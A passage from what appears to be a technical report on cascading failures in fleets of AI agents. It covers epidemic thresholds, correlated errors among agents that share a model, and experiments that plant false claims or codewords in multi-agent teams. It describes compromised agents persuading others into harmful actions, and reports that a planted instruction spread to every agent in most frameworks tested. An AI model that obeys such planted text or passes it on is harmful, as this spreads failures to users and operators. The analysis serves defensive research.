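The cap also fails if failures start in several segments. If an attacker plants one failure in each of the four segments, large outbreaks occur in all four only about 12% of the time. But with five failures per segment, each segment has about a 99% chance of a large outbreak, and the total can climb back to 58% of the fleet. A bad software update could have the same effect without an attacker.

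Nagaraj and Lee add a second network of links, along which a compromised agent can persuade its neighbours to take a harmful action. If technical links such as shared credentials contribute 0.8 to β and persuasion contributes 0.4, each is below 1, but the total is 1.2 and a large outbreak reaches 31% of the fleet. If persuasion alone contributes more than 1, splitting only the technical network does not prevent large outbreaks, however many segments there are.

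Adding the two numbers assumes that an agent that has been persuaded can also pass on the technical compromise. If it can only persuade other agents, the threshold depends on the larger of the two numbers, and the same fleet would be safe. Nagaraj and Lee recommend auditing against the sum because it gives an earlier warning.

### The epidemic threshold

The outbreak equation needs only an average number of links. When the actual network is available, its spectral radius gives a more specific threshold. Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks*, use a standard model in which members recover and can fail again. At each step, a failed member infects each healthy neighbour with probability b and recovers with probability r. While failures are rare, the probability pᵢ that member i has failed follows

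pᵢ(t+1) ≈ (1 − r)pᵢ(t) + b Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ(t),

where A is the adjacency matrix. If λ is its spectral radius, a small disturbance eventually multiplies by 1 − r + bλ per step. It grows if bλ is greater than r.

Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié give the spectral radius of three simple networks in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*. The last column of the table below assumes that a failed agent has a 20% chance of recovering at each step.

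| Network of 100 agents | Links | Spectral radius | Failures grow if b is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star (a hub linked to 99 others) | 99 | √99, or 9.95 | 2.0% |
| Ring (each linked to two neighbours) | 100 | 2 | 10% |
| Complete (all linked to all) | 4,950 | 99 | 0.2% |

The star has one fewer link than the ring, but its threshold is one-fifth as high. Its hub can infect many others, and any of them can reinfect the hub after it recovers.

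The threshold is more reliable for ruling out a widespread failure than for predicting one. The equation above treats neighbours' failures as independent. In the exact model, which drops this assumption, the threshold can be higher than the equation gives but never lower, according to *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound for the epidemic threshold* (2014).

The ring shows how large the gap can be when members fail only once. Draief and colleagues study a model in which a failed member has one chance to infect each neighbour and then drops out permanently, so failures should grow if bλ exceeds 1. At b = 80%, bλ is 1.6 for the ring. But the outbreak can only spread left or right from where it started, and it stops in each direction at the first link that does not transmit. It reaches nine members on average, whether the ring has a hundred or a million.

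In the star, the number of agents a failure reaches depends heavily on where it starts. With 100 agents and b = 9%, bλ is 0.90, just below the threshold. Counting the agent that fails first, a failure at the hub reaches about 9.9 agents on average, while a failure elsewhere reaches about 1.9. The formula gives the same value in both cases.

Networks without cycles are a more serious problem for using the spectral radius as a safety score. Suppose ten agents form a pipeline, each sending its work only to the next. The entries of Aᵏ count the paths of k steps. No path in the pipeline has more than nine steps, so A¹⁰ contains only zeros. Every eigenvalue of A must therefore be zero, which makes the spectral radius 0.

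The formula therefore sets no limit on b, although an error at the first agent can reach all ten. If each agent passes an error on 90% of the time, the error reaches the last agent 39% of the time, and an average of 6.5 agents are wrong. The matrix (I − bA)⁻¹ gives this average, much as a similar inverse of the leverage matrix gave banks' total losses.

A star does not count as a network without cycles in this sense, because its links work in both directions.

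In this model, extra links can only add risk. Hoang and Nguyen prove that, in networks with two-way links, an isolated community never has a lower threshold than the whole network. They tested this on contact data from 369 residents of the English town of Haslemere. Failures persist in the whole network if b/r exceeds about 0.16, while the eight communities, if isolated, have thresholds between 0.20 and 0.39. With b/r at 0.296, two communities would have been safe in isolation, but the simulated infection persisted in all eight. At a ratio of 0.18, failures would die out in every community if each were isolated, but would persist in the connected network.

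### When extra links protect

A member may also fail only after several of its neighbours have failed. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) studied a rule under which a member fails once at least a fraction φ of its neighbours has failed. If φ is 18%, a single failed neighbour is enough to make a member with five neighbours fail (one in five is 20%), but not a member with six (one in six is about 17%).

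A small failure can spread widely only if the members that a single neighbour can bring down form a large connected group. Let pₖ be the share of members with k neighbours, and z the average number of neighbours. A link is k times as likely to lead to a member with k neighbours as to a member with one, and a failure that arrives along one link can leave along k − 1 others. While failures are rare, they therefore multiply at each step by

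Σ k(k − 1)pₖ / z,

with the sum running over values of k up to 1/φ. The table compares this factor with the reproduction number of an epidemic on the same random network.

| Average number of neighbours | Epidemic, 30% chance per link | Watts's rule, φ = 18% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 3.6 | 0.03 |

Under Watts's rule, large cascades are possible only when members have between about 1 and 5.8 neighbours on average. With fewer links, the network is too fragmented for failures to spread far. With more, each neighbour counts for less, so few members react to just one failure. The epidemic number, by contrast, rises with every added link.

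Caccioli describes Gai and Kapadia's version for banks, in which each bank divides its lending equally among its borrowers. As the number of links increases, the chance of a large cascade first rises and then falls, but the cascades that do happen get larger.

The rule that applies to an AI agent depends on what the agent does with its inputs. An agent that takes a majority vote among nine reviews follows something like Watts's rule, and more reviews can protect it if their errors are independent. An agent that carries out any instruction in its inbox behaves more like a person in an epidemic. A fleet can contain both kinds, so an operator would have to test how agents respond to one, two or three bad inputs before deciding whether to add links. Researchers have started to fit thresholds of this kind to language-model agents.

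Watts found that giving members different thresholds makes large cascades possible in a wider range of networks, because some members will have very low thresholds. Variation in the number of links has the opposite effect on average, because the members that one failure can bring down are then mostly those with few links, which have few others to pass the failure to. However, a network with a few very well-connected members is more exposed if the initial failure hits one of them.

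### Coupled networks and shifted load

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, studied two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer, and neither works without the other. To keep working, a station or computer must also remain connected to the main part of its own network. When some stations fail, their computers fail too. This cuts other computers off from the main part of their network, which disables more stations, and the cycle can continue.

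For two random networks with an average of k links per member, suppose a fraction p survives the initial failure. The fraction P still working at the end satisfies

P = p[1 − exp(−kP)]².

A single network has the same equation without the square, which appears because a member now has to stay connected in both networks. The square changes how the system collapses. With k = 4, the results are:

| Members removed at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled networks |
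|---|---|---|
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually to nothing, while the coupled pair loses its last third all at once. Without any initial failure, a single network needs more than 1 link per member to hold together, and each coupled network needs about 2.46.

Coupling also reverses a result about hubs. A single network with a few highly connected members survives random failures well, because most failures hit members with few connections. In a coupled pair, a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner in the other network and fail when that partner fails. Buldyrev and colleagues assume that every member depends on exactly one partner and has no backup. This is a harsh assumption, because some real systems have fallbacks, such as a human operator who can run a power station by hand.

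A failure can also spread by shifting work onto other agents, without any error passing between them. Suppose five agents share 400 requests a minute equally and each can handle 100. If one fails, the other four are at capacity. If a second fails, the remaining three would need to handle about 133 each, so they all fail. A matrix of message links would not have predicted these failures.

In *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, Motter and Lai modelled this on larger networks. Every pair of members exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest route, and each member can carry its normal load plus a margin. When a member fails, traffic takes new routes and may overload other members. In networks of about 5,000 members with a few heavily used hubs and a 20% margin, removing one high-load member disabled or disconnected more than 3,000. Removing a random member usually did little damage.

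When every member had exactly three links, no such cascade occurred even with a margin of 5%. The western US power grid also has a fairly even number of links per station, but its load is uneven, so counting links would not have identified the most dangerous station. In the model, attacking one high-load station cut the grid's largest connected part to less than half its size, even when every station could carry twice its normal load.

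Overloads can also start far from the first failure. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) uses a version of the same model and gives an example in which the lines that overloaded were far from the one that broke, so a neighbour-by-neighbour inspection would miss them.

### Warning signs

If nobody knows the network well enough to calculate a threshold, its behaviour may still give some warning. Scheffer and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, proposed several general signs, including slower recovery from small disturbances and rising variance. A simple model shows where they come from. Suppose a fleet's error rate deviates from normal by x, and that at each step

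x(t+1) = a·x(t) + a random shock.

Disturbances stop fading at the threshold, a = 1. A disturbance shrinks by half in one step at a = 0.5 and in almost seven steps at a = 0.9. If the shocks have a variance of 1, the variance of x is 1/(1 − a²), which is 1.3 at a = 0.5, 5.3 at a = 0.9 and 10.3 at a = 0.95.

The variance of x can easily give a false alarm. If customers start sending harder tasks and the shocks double in size, the variance quadruples. At a = 0.5 it rises from 1.3 to 5.3, about the same increase as if a had risen to 0.9, although the fleet is no closer to the threshold. Estimating a directly avoids this confusion but needs a lot of data. With 50 observations and a true value of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.12, so estimates from 0.26 to 0.74 would be unsurprising.

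Real transitions are rare, which makes this worse. Suppose 1 fleet in 100 is approaching a threshold, and an alarm detects 80% of those but also goes off for 5% of the healthy ones. Only about 14% of alarms would then be real. We can't detect this problem by studying only systems that collapsed, because that leaves out the systems that showed the same signs and were fine.

Warning signs can also be absent, because they appear only if the system moves towards the threshold slowly enough for someone to measure the change. A model update that raises *a* from 0.5 to 1.2 overnight gives no warning.

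Some systems also look stable when they are not. Near the upper limit of Watts's range, most members have so many neighbours that nearly every failure dies out at once. In one set of 1,000 simulated trials, with 1,000 members and 6.14 neighbours on average, one failure brought down the whole system and all the other cascades were small. Nothing beforehand distinguished that failure from the rest. Anyone watching the first few hundred failures would probably have concluded that the network was safe.

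Simple contagion gives more warning. As β rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the average outbreak grows from 2 agents to 10, so an operator who records the size of every small incident has a reasonable chance of noticing the change. Buldyrev and colleagues found that cascades in coupled networks take more stages the closer the networks are to the critical point. This slowing appears only after the initial failure, but it may leave some time to intervene.

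### Six agents or sixty

Most of the thresholds in this section are sharp only in an infinitely large network, but many fleets of cooperating agents are small. At β = 0.9, the formula for average outbreak size gives 10 agents, which is impossible in a fleet of six.

For such small fleets, an exact calculation can replace the formula. Allard, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2012), in *Exact solution of bond percolation on small arbitrary graphs*, give a method that builds up from one agent. If all n agents are linked and each link transmits with probability q, the probability that an outbreak reaches exactly l agents, including the first, is

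Q(l, n) = C(n − 1, l − 1) × Q(l, l) × (1 − q)^(l(n − l)).

Here C counts the ways to choose the other l − 1 agents. Q(l, l) is the probability that those l agents are all connected, and the last factor is the probability that no failure gets out to the rest. Q(l, l) itself is 1 minus the probabilities of all smaller outbreaks among l agents. For six agents, the results are:

| Agents that fail | β = 0.9 (q = 18%) | β = 1.5 (q = 30%) |
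|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.1% | 16.8% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 8.7% |
| 4 | 12.9% | 12.6% |
| 5 | 10.9% | 21.5% |
| 6 | 6.4% | 31.7% |

Below the supposed threshold of β = 1, one failure still takes down at least five of the six agents 17% of the time. Above it, the average outbreak reaches 68% of the fleet, twice the 34% predicted by the theory for infinitely large networks. The risk keeps rising through β = 1 without a sudden change. Allard and colleagues likewise find that in a network of 20 members, large outbreaks become common over a range rather than at a precise threshold.

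Their method also works for one-way links and irregular networks, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of members, and their simple program could handle about 25 members. For sixty agents, an operator would normally simulate many outbreaks on the actual network. The averages are closer to the theory at that size, but individual outbreaks still vary widely. At β = 1.5, a large outbreak in a random network of sixty agents reaches about 35 of them, with a standard deviation of roughly 10. With 60,000 agents, it reaches about 35,000, with a standard deviation of about 320.

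Large networks can also depart from the theory. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports global cascades in simulated networks of 10,000 members where Watts's formula for infinite networks rules them out. Such formulas also assume that short loops are rare, but real networks contain clusters of members who are all linked to one another. *The unreasonable effectiveness of tree-based theory for networks with clustering* (2010) compared such formulas with simulations of Watts's model. The formulas located the threshold accurately for a Facebook network and for the internet, but not for the other networks in the comparison.

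## Many agents running on the same model

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty software update to Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers crashed, and airlines, banks and hospitals had to cancel or delay services. The damage depended on how many computers ran the same software and received the same update. No computer passed the fault to another, so the reproduction number was 0. The thresholds in the previous section would therefore have shown no danger, and cutting the links between the computers would not have helped.

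A bad update to a model can affect every agent that runs on it. A malicious instruction that works on one of those agents will probably also work on the rest.

Research on this problem began with hiring and lending, and *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises the two founding papers. In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that algorithmic monoculture, where many decision makers adopt the same algorithm, can leave everyone worse off even if that algorithm beats every alternative they have, because their errors coincide. For example, once one firm has hired the top candidate on a shared list, the next firm gets the runner-up, though a separate evaluation might have found someone better. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues documented outcome homogenisation, where the same people get the same decision from models that different organisations deploy separately. Their work supports what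 *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) calls the "component sharing hypothesis", that shared models or training data increase this homogenisation.

### The effective number of independent agents

Correlation gives a simple way to put a number on shared exposure. Suppose each of N agents has a loss with variance v, and the average correlation between two agents' losses is r. The variance of the fleet's average loss is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N². This simplifies to

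v × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N.

The average loss of n fully independent agents has a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

| Average correlation r | Effective number, 100 agents | Limit as the fleet grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | none |
| 0.01 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

As a fleet grows, its effective size approaches a limit of 1/r, where r is the correlation between agents. At a correlation of 0.5, a fleet of 100 agents is equivalent to about 1.98 independent agents, and a fleet of a million is equivalent to about 2. Even a correlation of 0.01 roughly halves the effective size of a fleet of 100.

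Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, works out the limit for AI agents that manage people's investments. It is

1 / [(1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)],

where h is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from the individual client, ρ is the share of the remaining variation that all providers' models have in common, and H is the chance that two random agents use the same provider. In September 2026, one provider accounted for 80.5% of chatbot use, which gives an H of 0.66. With h = 0.4 and ρ = 0.48, millions of agents then count as about 2.0 independent ones. If every agent had a different provider, the figure would rise only to 3.5, because the providers' models still agree with each other. These numbers describe how alike the agents' views are, and in Kohli's simulations greater concentration on a few models did not increase market-wide selling.

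### Why the average correlation is not enough

The effective number describes the variance of the average loss but doesn't determine the worst losses, as two more fleets of 100 agents show. Every agent again has a 1% chance of losing 1 unit.

The grouped fleet has ten groups of ten agents. If one agent in a group fails, the whole group fails, and the groups fail independently of each other. In the common-shock fleet, all 100 agents fail together with a probability of about 0.09%. The rest of the time, each agent fails independently with a probability of about 0.91%.

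| | Grouped fleet | Common-shock fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1 | 1 |
| Average correlation | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Effective number of agents | 10 | 10 |
| 99% ES | 14.4 | 13.1 |
| 99.9% ES | 21 | 92 |
| Chance of losing all 100 units | 1 in 10^20 | about 1 in 1,090 |

At the 99% level, the grouped fleet even looks slightly more dangerous. The difference appears only further out in the tail, where an operator is least likely to have data.

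Even knowing the correlation between every pair of agents is not enough to determine how often all of them fail together. If three agents each fail half the time, independently, all three fail in 12.5% of cases. But their failures could instead follow four equally likely cases: all three fail, only the first fails, only the second fails, or only the third fails. Each agent still fails half the time and each pair still fails together a quarter of the time, but all three now fail in 25% of cases.

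Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point for any group of three or more models and measures how much it matters. Chen gave maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models of June 2026 such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, while standard statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. The prediction was about right for two models, and the gap widened as Chen added more.

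The 5.2% is only 17 of 330 problems, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0% to 8.1%. A wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail, so some of the 17 may not be real failures. But the result was similar on hard programming problems, where 18 models all failed the same 5 of 63.

When graduate-level science questions came with multiple-choice options, at least one model got each question right, but when Chen removed the options, all the models failed on 10 of 79. With dozens of models guessing among a few options, at least one will often guess correctly. Most studies of similarity between models use multiple-choice questions, so they may miss joint failures that would occur in open-ended work.

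### A floor under the fleet's losses

Nagaraj and Lee prove that a common shock sets a limit on what adding agents can achieve. They assume that agent k loses

Lₖ = M·B + ξₖ.

The common shock happens with probability p, and B is 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. M is the loss the shock causes at each agent. Agent k's own loss, ξₖ, is independent of the shock and of the other agents, and its average is μ.

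The proof averages these losses over the whole fleet. As the fleet grows, the agents' own losses average out to μ, but M·B stays the same because it is the same for everyone. The average loss therefore approaches μ in ordinary times and M + μ in a shock. Let τ be the level of the ES, such as 95%. If p is no larger than 1 − τ, the worst cases include every shock, and shocks make up a fraction p/(1 − τ) of them. The ES of the average loss then approaches

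M × p/(1 − τ) + μ.

With M = 1, p = 1%, a 95% level and no losses specific to individual agents, this floor is 0.01/0.05 = 0.20 per agent, while the expected loss is 0.01. Fleet B's ES was at this floor, at 20 units for 100 agents. If each agent also had an independent 1% chance of losing 1 unit, the floor would be 0.21. Adding agents would bring the ES per agent closer to 0.21 but never below it.

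### What can lower the floor

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the floor, and that only prevention or less sharing can. This doesn't follow from the theorem above. If an operator notices a bad update quickly and reverses nine-tenths of the damage, M falls from 1 to 0.1 and the floor falls from 0.20 to 0.02.

The conclusion comes from a separate theorem about irreversible harm. In its simplest case, the shock makes every exposed agent do irreversible harm of size θ, and no agent does such harm otherwise. The floor is then

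θ × g × (1 − c) × p/(1 − τ),

where g is the share of the fleet that is exposed and c is the share of the harm that prevention removes. Halving the exposed share lowers the floor exactly as much as preventing half the harm. Detection isn't in the formula because Nagaraj and Lee assume that it acts only after an irreversible action. Their result about a single firm's safeguards relied on nearly the same assumption, and the same objection applies: review that blocks harmful actions in advance would lower this floor too. They also acknowledge that there are more than two remedies once agents can persuade one another, because the exposed share then depends on who can send messages to whom.

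The formula makes reducing sharing look easier than it is, because it treats agents that leave the shared model as free of common shocks. Most would move to another model that many other agents use. The next table divides a fleet equally among several models, each with an independent 1% chance of failing completely.

| Models in the fleet | Chance that at least one fails | 95% ES per agent | 99% ES per agent | Chance that the whole fleet fails |
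|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.20 | 0.51 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.11 | 0.14 | 1 in 10^20 |

Going from one model to five doesn't change the 95% ES, because each failure is a fifth as large but failures are about five times as common, and all of them still fall within the worst 5% of cases. The 99% ES drops clearly, and the chance of total failure drops far more. An analyst who reported only the 95% figure would conclude that diversification had no benefit.

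This table shows the best case, because it assumes that different models fail independently.

### How alike different models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this question. It compares every pair of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and measures how often both models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

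| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, by random guessing | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same wrong answer, measured | 42.3% | 60.0% |

On Hugging Face, every pair of models agreed more than guessing would predict, and on HELM 97.5% of pairs did. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. But accurate models agreed more with each other even when they had different makers and architectures, so choosing a different supplier may help less as models improve. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

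Raw agreement would be misleading here, because two accurate models agree often simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a score called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models would give the same answer if they had the same accuracies as the pair being compared and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models give the same answer to 80% of a set of four-option questions. If each is right half the time, chance agreement is 33% and the score is 0.70. If each is right 80% of the time, chance agreement is 65% and the score is 0.42. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so an answer counts for less when a model gives it only slightly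 more probability than the other options.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity scores were higher in the more accurate groups. The researchers also had nine models judge the answers of others. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. An operator who uses one model to check another may therefore catch fewer errors than the checker's accuracy suggests.

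Measurements from 2026 mostly agree, though many use small or older models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among people. By the formula above, the three models count as 1.2 independent forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

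*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) is closer to what agents do. It tested seven models in 64 trading scenarios and measured how similar their trading was, counting only trading that did not correct a wrong price. Pairs of more capable models acted more alike. As randomly drawn groups of models got larger, the variance of the group's trading levelled off instead of falling towards zero.

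Even the effective number depends on the formula. *Hidden Clones* (2026) uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix and reports that 17 models for images and text have the power of 2.86 independent voters. The correlations averaged 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families, so the formula in this section gives at most 1.8 for the same models.

### Hard questions and similar models

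Models may also fail together because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time on the easy half of a test and 30% of the time on the hard half, and their errors on any given question are independent. Each model is right 60% of the time overall, so a calculation that ignores difficulty gives a 16% chance that both are wrong. The true figure is 25%, and their errors have a correlation of about 0.38, even though the models don't influence each other and share no fault.

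Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, re-examined data from the two leaderboards. They compared the methods of Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues with a model that also estimates the difficulty of each question and how tempting each wrong answer is. With that model, most of the excess correlation shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative.

Correcting for question difficulty can hide real similarity between models. Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so questions that all the models get wrong because of a shared weakness look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation nearly vanished. As they added models from other companies, it reappeared among the OpenAI models. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any correlation. On HELM, they could not tell whether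 difficulty or real similarity explained the correlation. On the Hugging Face data, models clustered by developer and family in a way that difficulty did not explain, so Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some monoculture there.

The distinction doesn't matter much for the size of a loss. If every agent gets the same hard task on the same day, they will fail together whatever the reason. But the distinction matters a lot for the remedy, because replacing half the models only helps if the models are the cause.

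A bigger obstacle to using these correlations for a fleet is that benchmarks give every model the same question, while the agents in a fleet usually work on different tasks. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 small open models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, which made thirty answers equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.59, and thirty answers were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. The high correlation within a model came from its tendency to miss a particular question by a particular amount. Apart from that tendency, the errors of two answers from one model to the same question were essentially independent.

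The correlation of 0.91 therefore applies to thirty agents that vote on one question, as in that study, where averaging thirty answers reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7%. Thirty agents that handle unrelated customers may make nearly independent errors even though they run on the same model, so the figure does not apply to them. They become correlated when something affects all of them at once, such as an update, an outage, an attack or a piece of news. Benchmark scores don't measure how often that happens, which is the p in Nagaraj and Lee's formula.

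### Shared suppliers

Organisations can also share exposure without knowing it, because their suppliers have customers in common. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates this for 60 AI vendors and 220 banks. Leytes used entirely synthetic data, did not fit them to any real country or vendor, and warns against reading any of the numbers as a forecast.

In the simulation, a compromised vendor can infect other vendors that serve the same bank. It also disrupts the banks that use it, and badly disrupted banks cause losses at the banks that lent to them. The median vendor serves 32 banks and the largest serves 194. The average loss was about 8.3 times as large when the first compromise hit a vendor in the most critical tier as when it hit one in the middle tier, although the vendors' criticality scores were only about 3.1 times as high.

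This illustrates why a list of vendors ranked by size could understate the differences between them. Leytes chose a method that gives a few vendors most of the customers, so the result isn't evidence of how concentrated the real vendor market is. Most of the danger from the largest vendor doesn't depend on contagion between vendors, because it serves 88% of the banks and a single bad update could reach all of those banks directly. To do the same calculation for real banks, a regulator would need to know each bank's AI vendors and the models those vendors use, because two banks with different vendors may still depend on the same model.

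### The case for sharing

A fleet that shares one model can be safer than one of independent agents if the model is reliable enough. Fleet A, with 100 independent agents that each fail 1% of the time, had a 95% ES of 0.034 per agent. By the formula for the floor, a shared model that fails with probability p has a 95% ES of 20p, so it does better if p is below 0.17%. The shared model therefore has to be about six times as reliable as each independent agent at the 95% level, and about 23 times as reliable at the 99% level.

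But nobody can buy 100 independent models. Compared with the fleet using ten independent models in the table above, a fleet using one shared model has the lower 95% ES if that model fails less than about 0.54% of the time, so it needs to be only about twice as reliable as each of the ten. It needs even less of an advantage if the ten models' failures are correlated. A company could plausibly achieve that reliability by spending its whole testing budget on one model. The whole fleet would still be much more likely to fail at once with a shared model, so the choice depends on how much worse a total failure is than several partial ones.

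In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) give a broader defense of sharing algorithms, mainly in hiring. Critics worry that anyone a shared algorithm rejects will be shut out everywhere. Kim and colleagues found some support for this worry. In their simulation, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, and about 20% of applicants got no interviews even when the firms chose their language models at random. If the rankings had been independent, about 0.3% would have got none.

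Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one, whichever algorithms the firms use. Kim and colleagues also simulated a market with a fixed number of jobs. Successful applicants got jobs they liked better, on average, when all the firms used the same model. The firms did best when each used a recent, accurate model, although recent models agreed with each other more than randomly selected models did.

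The argument about jobs is convincing for hiring, but it doesn't apply to system failure, because there is no fixed number of agents that can fail on the same day. Two of Hedden and Raghavan's other points do apply. Faults may be easier to find when outcomes depend on one algorithm instead of many. A shared system can also combine several different algorithms and keep much of the benefit of diversity, though they doubt whether this is always practical. In a fleet of agents, a combined system would still need protection against a fault in the component that combines the algorithms.

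When agents share a model, one repair can also reach every copy. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often could not stay running long enough to receive the correction, and technicians had to fix many by hand. A company that hosts its own AI model is in a better position because it can switch all its customers back to the previous version at once. It cannot do this for copies of an open model that customers have downloaded.

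Sending an update to 1% of a fleet first would keep most of the advantages of sharing. If a fault appears immediately, as it did in July 2024, the operator can stop the update before it affects the other 99%, and M falls from 1 to 0.01. A staged update gives much less protection against a fault that stays hidden until later or until an attacker triggers it, since every copy may have it by then.

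## How errors spread between language-model agents

Agents that exchange messages can pass mistakes to one another, whether or not they share a model. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to measure this, mostly by planting an error in a small team of agents and counting how many others adopt it. Some report reproduction numbers or spectral radii, which are used in epidemic formulas, but most of these numbers are less informative than they seem.

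### An epidemic model fitted to five agents

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how a single false claim moves through a team. Let pᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t. In each round, an agent that holds the claim passes it to each agent that reads its messages with probability b, and drops it with probability r:

pᵢ(t+1) = (1 − r)pᵢ(t) + (1 − pᵢ(t)) × [1 − Πⱼ (1 − b Aᵢⱼ pⱼ(t))].

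The product is the probability that no message passes the claim to agent i, so the term in square brackets is the probability that at least one does. While few agents hold the claim, the equation is nearly the same as the epidemic equation for networks, and the claim should spread if bλ is greater than r, where λ is the spectral radius. Xie and colleagues also express this condition as a risk ratio, bλ/r.

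The estimates of b and r come from experiments in which five agents ran for five rounds, with 20 trials for each network shape. The experiments used a planted random codeword rather than a false claim, and an agent counted as infected if its output contained the exact codeword. A false claim is harder to score because agents can reword it. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026), a keyword search found no agents repeating a false claim, although some posts restated it closely, and two language models that judged the same posts agreed on only 43.6% of the labels. But a codeword has no meaning, so an agent can't recognise it as false.

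The table gives the fitted values and the final coverage, which is the share of agents infected at the end. The spectral radii and ratios follow from the researchers' descriptions of the networks.

| Network of five agents | b | r | λ | bλ/r | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, with two-way links | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | infinite | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with random return links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0 to 1.73 | 0 to 74 | 82% |
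| Complete | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 59 | 98% |

Like the ten-agent pipeline in an earlier section, the one-way chain has no cycles, so the criterion predicts that the codeword will die out, but it reached 92% of the agents. Adding up the paths gives a much closer estimate. If each link has one chance to pass on the codeword, a b of 0.92 gives an average of 4.3 infected agents out of five, or 85%. The real agents had several rounds in which to pass it on.

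The fitted recovery rates are so close to zero that the ratio is almost useless. In the complete network, lowering r from 0.025 to 0.015 would raise the ratio from 59 to 99 but leave early growth at about 2.5 times per round. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend checking only whether bλ exceeds r.

The low recovery rates also come partly from the method. Once all five agents in a trial had repeated the codeword, the researchers counted them all as infected for the remaining rounds, which ruled out later recovery. The fit is weak evidence for the equation because it estimates two parameters from four data points per network.

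In a later test, the ratio rose even though the system had become much safer. Xie and colleagues built a layer that checks the claims in each message before passing it on. In a star network without this layer, they fitted a b of 0.42 and an r of 0.08, and the planted claim reached 80% of the agents. With the strictest checks, b fell to 0.04 and the claim reached 4% of the agents, but the fitted r fell to 0, so the ratio went from about 9 to infinity. The simpler condition for growth, bλ > r, was still met, though growth of 7% per round is hard to see in a short run.

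Meaningful text can spread as thoroughly as a codeword. The researchers tested six popular frameworks for building teams of agents by putting a plausible but outdated notice about a moved data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent adopted the notice in every run, even in teams with a reviewer. The test conditions favored spread, because agents normally follow their own instructions and the teams had only three or four members.

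How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In two star-shaped frameworks, an error planted in the central agent reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached about 10% of the team in one framework and 16% in the other. As with the earlier star of 100 agents, the spectral radius doesn't reflect this difference.

### Following an error along its paths

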